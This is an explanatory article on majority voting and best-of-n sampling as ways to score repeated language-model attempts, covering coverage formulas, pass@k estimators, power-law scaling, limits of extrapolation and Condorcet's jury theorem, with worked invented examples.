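# Majority voting and best-of-n sampling as upper-bound baselines for language model accuracy, and what they cost in tokens

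## Why one question gets many answers, and four ways to score them

Majority voting and best-of-n sampling are two ways to score a language model that answers the same question n times. Majority voting takes the most common answer among the n tries as the model's answer. Best-of-n sampling, at least when used as a baseline, counts the question as solved if any of the n tries matches the answer key. Both scores are usually higher than the accuracy of a single try, and evaluators often read them as estimates of how accurate the model could be with better training or a better way of picking among its answers. Both methods also multiply the number of tokens generated, because the model writes out every try in full.

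### From tokens to an answer distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic says a token is about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models, and UVA RC's *Terminology*, a University of Virginia glossary, says 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

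The temperature setting reshapes the probabilities before the sampler draws a token. A high temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At any positive temperature, two runs on the same question can diverge at the first token that has a serious alternative. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts may drift far apart and sometimes end in different answers.

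Even at temperature 0, a model on a real server often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test from September 2025 in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and on a shared server the order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. When the test was run with routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

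The effect matters more for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, minor rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the measured accuracy. Users cannot choose greedy decoding with some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of technical details for an earlier version, says the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset.

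Most of the variation between runs is in the reasoning, but the scores discussed here use only the final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) split each output into a reasoning path and a final answer. For arithmetic problems, their parser took the first number after the words "The answer is". Two outputs that reach $18 by different routes therefore count as the same answer, and thousands of distinct texts can yield only a handful of final answers.

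The probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the reasoning paths that end in it. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r, a | q), summed over every reasoning path r,

where q is the question and a is a final answer. These probabilities, one for each possible final answer, make up the answer distribution. Nobody can compute the sum directly, since there are far too many paths, but asking the model n times amounts to drawing n times from the distribution, and the draws give an estimate of it.

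The distribution of a model's answers changes with the prompt and temperature. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for one attempt per problem and 0.8 for a hundred, because a hundred attempts are more likely to include a correct one if they differ.

An attempt is one complete answer that the model generates independently of the others. When the model acts as an agent, operating software over many steps, one attempt is the whole run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for repeated trials assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent can break this assumption by deleting a file or booking a flight, so the evaluator must reset everything between runs to keep the attempts independent.

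### Three invented questions

A small invented example makes the differences between the scores easy to check by hand. A model faces three questions, with these answer distributions:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 70% | three at 10% each |
| Question 2 | 30% | seven at 10% each |
| Question 3 | 10% | one at 60%, three at 10% each |

The model's single-attempt accuracy is the mean of its chances of being right on the three questions, (70 + 30 + 10) / 3, or 36.7%. The model's most probable answer to a question is called its modal answer. On question 2, the model is usually wrong, but the correct answer is still the modal answer because the errors are spread over seven alternatives. On question 3, the modal answer is a mistake the model makes six times out of ten.

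Each attempt uses 2,000 output tokens, about 1,500 words of reasoning and answer. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, an attempt costs $0.02.

### Four scores from the same attempts

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, asked each of nine models the same questions several times and combined the answers in four ways: average, majority vote, best-of-n and worst-of-n. The table applies all four to invented questions, with five hypothetical attempts at each. The correct answer is always A, and the common mistake on question 3 is B.

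| | Five final answers | Average | Majority vote | Best-of-5 | Worst-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, A, A, A, A | 100% | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | A, D, A, G, B | 40% | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | B, A, B, B, D | 20% | wrong | right | wrong |
| All three | | 53.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3% |

The average is the share of attempts that are correct. As the number of attempts grows, it approaches the single-attempt accuracy, here 36.7%. The 53.3% in the table is higher by chance, which can easily happen with fifteen attempts. Developers' headline figures are mostly averages of this kind. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash excludes majority voting from its "single attempt" results and averages several trials on the smaller benchmarks. Meta averages 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. But according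 to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), published single-attempt scores too often rest on one run, and papers too rarely state how many runs they used.

The majority vote takes the most frequent final answer and scores only that one. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. On question 2, A wins with two votes out of five. Ties need a rule, such as choosing randomly among the leading answers. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, but thought it could extend to open-ended text given a good test of whether two texts agree.

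Under best-of-n, a question counts as right if at least one attempt is correct. This is the score you would get with an oracle, a selector that knows the answer key and picks a correct attempt whenever there is one. Under worst-of-n, a question counts as right only if every attempt is correct. On question 1, one wrong attempt out of five would have changed the last column to "wrong".

The four scores are not free to fall in any order. Let c be the number of correct attempts out of n on one question. The average is c/n, best-of-n is 1 when c is at least 1, and worst-of-n is 1 only when c equals n. In all other cases the last two are 0. The average therefore always lies between worst-of-n and best-of-n. So does the vote, for a different reason, which is that it can only return an answer that some attempt gave. If the winning answer is correct, at least one attempt was correct, and best-of-n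 has scored the question too. If all n attempts are correct, the vote has nothing else to return. These relations hold on every question and so they hold for the mean over all questions:

worst-of-n ≤ average ≤ best-of-n

worst-of-n ≤ majority vote ≤ best-of-n

No such rule connects the vote with the average. When more than half the attempts are correct, the vote is always right, so it scores at least as high as the average. When fewer than half are correct, the result depends on how often the wrong attempts agree with each other. Suppose the three wrong attempts at question 2 had all ended in D. The average would still be 40% and best-of-5 would still mark the question right, but the vote would go to D. The vote is the only one of the four scores that depends on which wrong answers the model gives as well as how many.

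Voting helps as often as it does because wrong attempts tend to give different answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, gives the intuition that a problem has many wrong answers but typically very few ways to answer it correctly. Question 3 is an exception because its errors concentrate on one answer, so the vote does worse than a single attempt chosen at random. For questions that an attempt simply gets right or wrong, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) puts the threshold at a 50% chance of being right, above which repetition favours the correct answer and below which it favours the wrong one. When there are several different wrong answers, the correct one can win even if its chance is well below 50%, as on question 2.

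Balachandran and colleagues describe best-of-n and worst-of-n as measures of the upper and lower bounds on a model's performance. The arithmetic above supports only a bound on the score anyone could get by picking among those particular n attempts. Another attempt can raise best-of-n but never lower it, and the reverse is true for worst-of-n, so neither figure means much unless n is reported with it.

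The range varies with the model and the task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times on 31.2%. On another group of tasks, the two figures for GPT-6 Astra were equal, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

### Names and origins

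"Best-of-n" is the name most likely to mislead, because it refers to two different procedures. The oracle version uses the answer key to pick a correct attempt, so it exists only in evaluation. The other version uses a reward model, a second network trained to score answers, to rate the n attempts, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. This works without a key, in a product as well as in a test, but it can return a wrong answer even when one of the n attempts is correct. On the five attempts at question 3, the oracle always picks the lone A, while a reward model picks it only if it rates that attempt above three Bs and a D. Reward-model best-of-n can therefore equal oracle best-of-n on the same attempts but never exceed it.

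The oracle's score is also called pass@k or coverage. Chen and colleagues used pass@k, where k is the number of attempts and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, and they noted that this amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, prefer "coverage", the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, and treat it as equivalent to pass@k. Majority voting appears as self-consistency in the work of Wang and colleagues, as maj1@k in the Minerva paper and maj@n elsewhere, and as cons@64, short for a consensus of 64 samples, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pass@64 and cons@64 can therefore differ widely even when they are computed from the same 64 attempts. Worst-of-n is usually called pass^k, a name from *τ-bench* (2024), which used it to measure consistency in jobs like customer service. With a single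 attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average score, which is why pass@1 is the common name for single-attempt accuracy.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem, had a trained verifier estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the top-rated one. They also reported coverage, under the name test@N. In the same year, Chen and colleagues made pass@k the standard measure for code. They credited the metric to *SPoC*, in which Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) searched for working translations of pseudocode into programs. Self-consistency followed in 2022. In its best-known result, majority voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, the problem set that Cobbe and colleagues had released.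 The lower figure comes from greedy decoding rather than from averaging the 40 samples, so the gain of 17.9 points is not exactly the difference between vote and average on the same attempts. Cobbe and colleagues mixed settings in a similar way, with temperature 0 for test@1 and 0.7 for test@100. The ordering of the four scores is not guaranteed to hold in comparisons like these, because the scores being compared come from different attempts.

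## Best-of-n with an answer key

The best-of-5 score of 100% in the worked example was partly luck. Five new attempts at question 3 would often all fail, because the model gets it right only one time in ten. Repeating the whole exercise many times and averaging the best-of-5 scores would give a stable number, the coverage at five attempts, which depends only on how likely the model is to get each question right in one attempt.

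### The coverage formula

Let p be that probability for one question. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and

coverage of one question = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The coverage of a benchmark is the mean of this over its questions. For the three invented questions it comes to:

| | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
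| Question 1 | 70% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Question 3 | 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| Mean | 36.7% | 74.6% | 87.4% | 99.8% |

The expected best-of-5 score is therefore 74.6%. There is a 34% chance that all three questions get at least one correct answer in five attempts, so the 100% in the worked example was not unusual. With 50 attempts, question 3 is almost certain to count as solved, even though its most common answer is wrong.

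The formula has to be applied to each question separately. Putting the average accuracy of 36.7% into it gives 89.8% at n = 5, which is far too high. The first or second attempt usually solves question 1, so the extra attempts are mostly wasted, while question 3 needs more than five. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the error always goes in this direction, because among benchmarks with the same average accuracy, coverage is highest when all questions are equally hard.

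The ranking of two models can therefore change as n grows. A model that answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and never solves the other half has a single-attempt accuracy of 45%, but its coverage cannot exceed 50%. A model with a 10% chance of solving each question has a coverage of 10% at one attempt and 99.5% at 50 attempts.

### Estimating coverage from a pool of attempts

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate coverage from N attempts at each question, of which c are correct. They usually want coverage at a smaller number of attempts, k. Scoring only the first k would give the correct value on average, but it would leave the other attempts unused.

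The standard estimator, which comes from Chen and colleagues, uses the whole pool. Take any k of the N attempts, chosen without looking at the results. They are k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. There are C(N, k) ways to choose such a group, and C(N − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The share of all-failure groups is an average over groups that each have the same chance of failing, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Subtracting the share from 1 gives an unbiased estimate of coverage:

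1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

If there are fewer than k failures in the pool, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Using 2/10 as the success rate in the coverage formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672. This estimate is too low because it amounts to drawing five attempts from the pool with replacement. The same failure can then come up twice, which makes a draw of only failures too likely.

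This may look backwards, because 0.672 is exactly right if p really is 20%. But the evaluator sees only c, and with p = 20% a pool of ten will often contain no correct attempts, or one, or three. What matters is how each method does on average over all those pools:

| Correct attempts out of 10 | Probability if p = 20% | Observed rate in the formula | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
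| 1 | 26.8% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 0.990 or more | 1 |
| Average over all pools | | 0.594 | 0.672 |

The shortcut comes out about 8 points low on average, and the unbiased estimator hits the true value.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the estimator's variance at k = 1 and k = N, where N is the number of attempts in the pool. For p = 20% and a pool of ten, the formulas give a standard deviation of 0.13 for single-attempt accuracy and 0.31 for coverage at k = 10, where the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over many questions reduces both. The estimator also works only up to k = N, because it can't draw more attempts than the pool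 contains.

### How far coverage rises in practice

The best-known measurements come from Brown and colleagues, who in 2024 drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two Llama 3 models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), formal proofs in the Lean language (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). They stopped at 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt at a software issue is a long session of editing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of those issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%.

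Weak models showed some of the steepest rises. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The higher figure is only 10 of the 140 problems, and the lower is roughly 280 correct programs among 1.4 million. Pythia-160M, a far smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though lucky guesses may account for some of that. All eight Pythia models stayed at zero on CodeContests through 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

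For most models and tasks, a curve with two fitted constants described the rise well:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are both negative, so that the exponent shrinks towards zero and coverage climbs towards 1. The fit was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Even where the curve fits, it does so better at large k than at small. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.44% at 10,000. The curve through those two points has b ≈ −0.54 and implies 11% for a single attempt, but the model's actual single-attempt accuracy, which Bay and Yearick computed from the same data, was 27%.

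These models are old, and current ones do far better in a single attempt. Coverage still rises substantially in newer results, at least on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Coverage was 27% with one run, then 34%, 40%, 45% and 49% with two, four, eight and sixteen. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), models had to answer two linked subproblems correctly in the same attempt. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B went from 19.6% to 38.4% with 128 attempts, and the mean over eight models went from 8.2% to 33.3% at the largest number tried. That paper's sampling settings changed with the number of attempts, so the extra attempts may not account for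 all of the improvement.

The largest pools of attempts for recent models come from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for correct answers to practice problems. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after such training, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with up to 1,024 attempts. The first two rows below are puzzles from *The Invisible Leash?*, given to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The third is a planning puzzle from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, given to Qwen3-14B.

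| Task | n | Before training: one attempt, then n | After training: one attempt, then n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 12%, 100% | 96%, 100% |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 4%, 40% | 28%, 30% |
| BoxNet | 1,024 | 3.8%, 34.0% | 9.9%, 51.0% |

Training raised single-attempt accuracy in every row, but coverage at large n stayed level, fell or rose. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, coverage at 8,192 attempts fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Cheng and colleagues found that higher accuracy with lower coverage was the most common pattern, especially in mathematics. Coverage on a single question rises with p, so a fall in a benchmark's coverage means that p dropped on some questions even though the average rose. When n is in the thousands, nearly all the change in coverage comes from questions the model rarely solves.

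### Why a benchmark's failure rate falls slowly

The failure rate is 1 minus coverage. For one question it is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. If p = 50%, the failure rate after ten attempts is about 0.1%. But the fitted curve implies a much slower fall for the benchmark as a whole. When coverage is close to 1, minus its logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate, so a coverage of exp(a·k^b) means a failure rate of about |a|·k^b. This is a power law, so each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the failure rate by the same factor.

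*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) plots 128 MATH problems separately for the Pythia models. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems falls as a power law because the problems vary in difficulty. If p is a model's success rate per attempt on a question, then after k attempts it has almost certainly solved the questions with p well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with p well below 1/k. The failure rate at k is therefore roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k, which shrinks slowly as k grows if many questions have success rates close to zero.

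To make this exact, suppose that near zero the density of success rates across questions behaves like C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b (this b is positive, the opposite sign to the fitted one). The failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density. Substituting p = z/k, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, turns (1 − z/k)^k into e^(−z) for large k and takes a factor of k^(−b) outside the integral. What remains is a constant, and the result is

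failure rate ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the failure rate requires this kind of pile-up near zero. Without one, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. The three invented questions are an example, since the hardest has p = 10% and the failure rate at large k is just a third of 0.9^k.

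The beta distribution is the easiest case to work through. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), so a small α puts many questions' success rates near zero. The mean success rate is α/(α + β). If α = 0.5 and β = 1, the mean is one third, so the first attempt solves a third of the questions. The remaining questions are harder than average, and the second attempt solves only a fifth of them. The third solves a seventh of what then remains, the fourth a ninth, and so on. After 100 failed attempts at a question, the next has a 1 in 203 chance of success.

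Multiplying the remaining shares together (2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × …) gives the exact failure rate, and for large k it approaches 0.886/√k. In the general formula, which Bay and Yearick derive, the power is k^(−α). The table compares this benchmark with one where every question has p = 1/3:

| Attempts | Failure rate, beta distribution | Failure rate, all questions at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
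| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | effectively 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | effectively 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | effectively 0 |

Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many when α is 0.5 and about seven times as many when α is 0.35.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also derives curves of this shape, using an idealised model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. In one version, the failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, and the mathematics is the same as above except for an extra factor for the highest coverage the model can reach. Levi's fits to the curves of Brown and colleagues give an exponent of about 0.35. In the other version, all questions are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so k attempts raise coverage less than k independent ones would. Both versions fit the published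 curves well, so they cannot be distinguished from a coverage curve alone.

Results for individual questions suggest that the average failure rate falls slowly because questions vary in difficulty, rather than because attempts are correlated. If correlation were the cause, the failure rate on single questions would fall slowly too, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it does not. Bay and Yearick tested for correlation directly in five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. After they allowed for difficulty, the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007, as expected when a program draws each attempt independently from the same distribution.

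*DecompRL* (2026) interprets the fitted curve, exp(a·k^b), in terms of question difficulty. If a question's difficulty is the logarithm of the average number of attempts it takes, the curve implies that difficulty follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. A question might then have several sources of difficulty and be as hard as the worst of them. The idea is suggestive, but the curve fits too loosely to be much evidence for it.

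### Predicting coverage at larger n

Generating ten thousand attempts per question takes many tokens, so it would be useful to predict coverage at large k from a small pool of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues identify four problems with the obvious method, which is to plot coverage against k on logarithmic axes and extend the line. The points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and some are noisier than others. Some benchmarks do not follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at large k.

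The last problem, and the hardest to spot, is that the questions that dominate the failure rate at large k account for only a small part of the failures in a small pool of attempts. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2. At ten attempts the first term is 5% and the second is 1.3%, so a fitted line mostly follows the first and predicts a steep fall. At 1,000 attempts the first term has dropped to 0.05%, but the second is still 0.5%.

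Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across questions follow a beta distribution. They find the α and β that make the observed counts of correct attempts most likely, then use them to compute coverage at any k. They also give hard questions a larger share of the attempts, because coverage at large k is nearly the same whether an easy question has a success rate of 25% or 75%. In tests on CodeContests, MATH and a set of harmful prompts, they predicted coverage from at most 1,000 attempts in total per benchmark of 100 to 200 questions, and compared the predictions with results from 10,000 real attempts per question. Their method gave the closest predictions of those they tried. The straight-line method sometimes predicted coverage above 100%.

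This is an improvement, but it relies on the beta distribution being right in a region where the pool provides no data. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose every question in one benchmark has p = 50%, while another benchmark is split evenly between questions with p = 100% and questions with p = 0. Single attempts succeed half the time in both, so with one attempt per question, no number of questions can distinguish the two benchmarks. But coverage at two attempts is 75% in the first and 50% in the second. In general, N attempts per question determine coverage up to k = N and, except in special cases, no further. Adding questions makes the estimates up to k = N more precise but doesn't determine coverage at larger k.

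They then measured how wide the uncertainty is, using the 10,000-attempt data that Brown and colleagues published. They imagined an evaluator with unlimited questions of the same mix but only 16 or 64 attempts at each, and computed every failure rate at k = 1,000 that would be consistent with the results:

| Task and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range consistent with 16 attempts | Range consistent with 64 attempts |
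|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The two ends of the range for Llama-3-70B on MATH differ by a factor of more than 2,600. In terms of coverage, they are 92.4% and almost 100%, a difference that matters less for a rough score than for estimating the power law's exponent. The narrow ranges at 64 attempts assume an unlimited supply of questions, so that the counts contain no noise. For real benchmarks with a hundred or so questions, the ranges are much wider.

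On GSM8K, the beta forecast greatly underestimated the failure rate because of one question. Llama-3-70B solved that question 13 times in 10,000 attempts, but had a success rate above 20% on every other question in the data. A smooth distribution can't capture a single outlier like this. Fitted to 64 attempts per question, the beta forecast predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, while the best estimate from the full data was 0.21%. On the other three rows, the forecast failure rate was too high, by 6% to 43% of the estimated value.

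In the ChatGPT Agent results, each doubling of the number of runs, from 1 to 16, raised coverage by about one percentage point less than the doubling before: 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and then 4.0 points. Epoch AI extended this pattern until the gains reached zero, which adds another 6 points and gives a ceiling of about 55%. But the last doubling also cut the failure rate by about 7%. If later doublings did the same, coverage would be about two thirds at 1,024 runs and still rising. Sixteen runs are too few to show which extrapolation is right.

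Epoch AI also estimated a combined ceiling for the models of the time. Its article index, *AI in math*, reports that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by October 2025, and that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might have raised this to 64%. Such a ceiling applies only to the models used to estimate it. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when Epoch AI later ran GPT-5.4 ten times on FrontierMath's harder fourth tier, coverage was 38%, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

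### What coverage converges to

As k grows, (1 − p)^k goes to zero for every question with p above zero, however small, and stays at 1 for a question with p = 0. Coverage therefore tends to

1 − π₀,

where π₀ is the share of questions that the model has no chance at all of getting right.

No finite pool can measure π₀, because a question with p = 0 and one with a tiny p look the same until the first success. After 10,000 failures in a row, a 95% confidence bound still allows p to be as high as 0.03%, and a question with that success rate would almost certainly be solved in 100,000 attempts. Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, so its coverage there was 38%. With unlimited attempts, its coverage could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. Singh and Singh prove that the failure rate at 2k attempts can be no lower than the square of the failure rate at k,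 so even coverage at 20,000 attempts could be anywhere from 38% to 61%, before allowing for sampling error. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for confidence intervals. The data give a useful lower bound, but no useful upper bound, on the share of questions a model could ever solve and on coverage far beyond the size of the pool.

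The limit also may not mean much, because the model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. With plain sampling, every text within the maximum output length therefore has some chance of appearing. For any question with a correct answer that fits, p is above zero and the limit is 100%, even for a very bad model. When p is exactly zero, the cause is mostly the sampler. Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a correct answer that needs one of those tokens can never appear. Brown and colleagues sampled this way on CodeContests but not on MATH or GSM8K. A sampling setting can therefore change π₀ without any change to the model.

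Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a question as accessible only if p is above a set threshold. A pool of attempts can show reasonably well whether it is, provided the threshold is not far below 1/N. The questions that remain unsolved are still worth checking. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed on just one of 128 GSM8K problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong.

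## Majority vote and the most common answer

A correct answer wins a majority vote only if the model gives it more often than any single wrong answer. One that appears once in a thousand attempts will eventually count towards coverage, but it will almost never win a vote. The limit of majority voting therefore depends on which answer the model gives most often, and on hard benchmarks that limit can be far below the coverage of the same attempts.

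### Counting the votes

Majority voting is a plurality rule, since the winning answer does not need more than half the votes. An absolute majority rule would return an answer only if more than half the attempts gave it.

Ties matter most when n is small. If a random draw settles them, a vote between two attempts is no more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose each attempt is independently right with probability p. Both are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the draw picks it half the time, so the total is p. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead break ties using the probabilities that the model assigned to the attempts, in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) first described random tie-breaking, then discovered that his code had been choosing the alphabetically first answer. Across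 5,000 rounds of random tie-breaking, one model's score on his 198 questions ranged from 36.2% to 38.3%, so tie-breaking can change a score by about two points even with 64 attempts per question.

Some attempts end without a readable answer, often because the model reaches its length limit. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) counts such an attempt toward the budget but not as a vote. If the evaluator's program instead treats "unreadable" as an answer, that answer can win the vote. On one of Bahuguna's questions, 33 of 65 attempts were unreadable, an absolute majority. Dropping unreadable attempts is also a problem because those that hit the length limit are the long ones, not a random sample. Bahuguna declined to score a planned replication on another model because 29% of its attempts had hit the limit.

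The evaluator also has to decide when two answers count as the same. Suppose the model writes the correct answer to question 2 in the worked example as 0.5, 1/2 or 50%, equally often. Unless the scoring program merges these forms, each has a probability of 10%, the same as each of the seven wrong answers, so the correct answer is no longer the most common.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on the accuracy of voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number n of voters who are each right with the same probability p, independently of each other. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that more than half of them are:

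P(n) = Σ C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If p is above 1/2, P(n) rises towards 1 as voters join. If p is below 1/2, it falls towards 0. The reason is easiest to see by adding two voters to a group of n = 2m − 1. They can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. Subtracting the cases where they spoil a correct result from those where they rescue a wrong one gives

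P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m)·[p(1 − p)]^m·(2p − 1),

which has the same sign as 2p − 1.

Repeated attempts by one model at one question fit two of the theorem's premises well, since they are independent and all have the same p. But p can easily be below 1/2 on a hard question, and most questions have more than two possible answers. The theorem also applies to each question separately, and p varies between questions, so a model's 60% score on a benchmark can't be used as p.

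Even for yes-or-no questions, average accuracy is a poor guide to the limit that majority-vote accuracy approaches as samples are added. If p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly on one attempt, the limit is the share of questions with p above 1/2, plus half the share with p exactly 1/2. Suppose a model is right on 60% of attempts, and two attempts at the same question are both right 42% of the time. By the formulas in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), the limit could be anywhere from 24% to 96%. At both extremes, the model always solves 24% of the questions, never solves 4%, and has a p very close to 1/2 on the other 72%. With enough samples, voting gets that 72% wrong if p is just below 1/2 and right if p is just above it.

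Votes from different models are not independent when the models have similar weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

With more than two possible answers, the vote can succeed even if p is below 1/2. Having many possible answers helps the vote if only the wrong votes scatter, as they do on question 2. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that voting fails when there are many possible answers because the votes scatter, which would be true if all answers were about equally likely.

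### Convergence to the modal answer

Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely answer to a question, p₂ the probability of the second most likely, and δ = p₁ − p₂. As n grows, the share of attempts that give each answer approaches that answer's probability, by the law of large numbers. Once every share is within δ/2 of its probability, the most likely answer has a share above p₁ − δ/2, and every other answer has a share below p₂ + δ/2. These two bounds are equal, so the most likely answer wins the vote. With probability 1, all the shares eventually stay within δ/2 of their probabilities, and the result of the vote stops changing.

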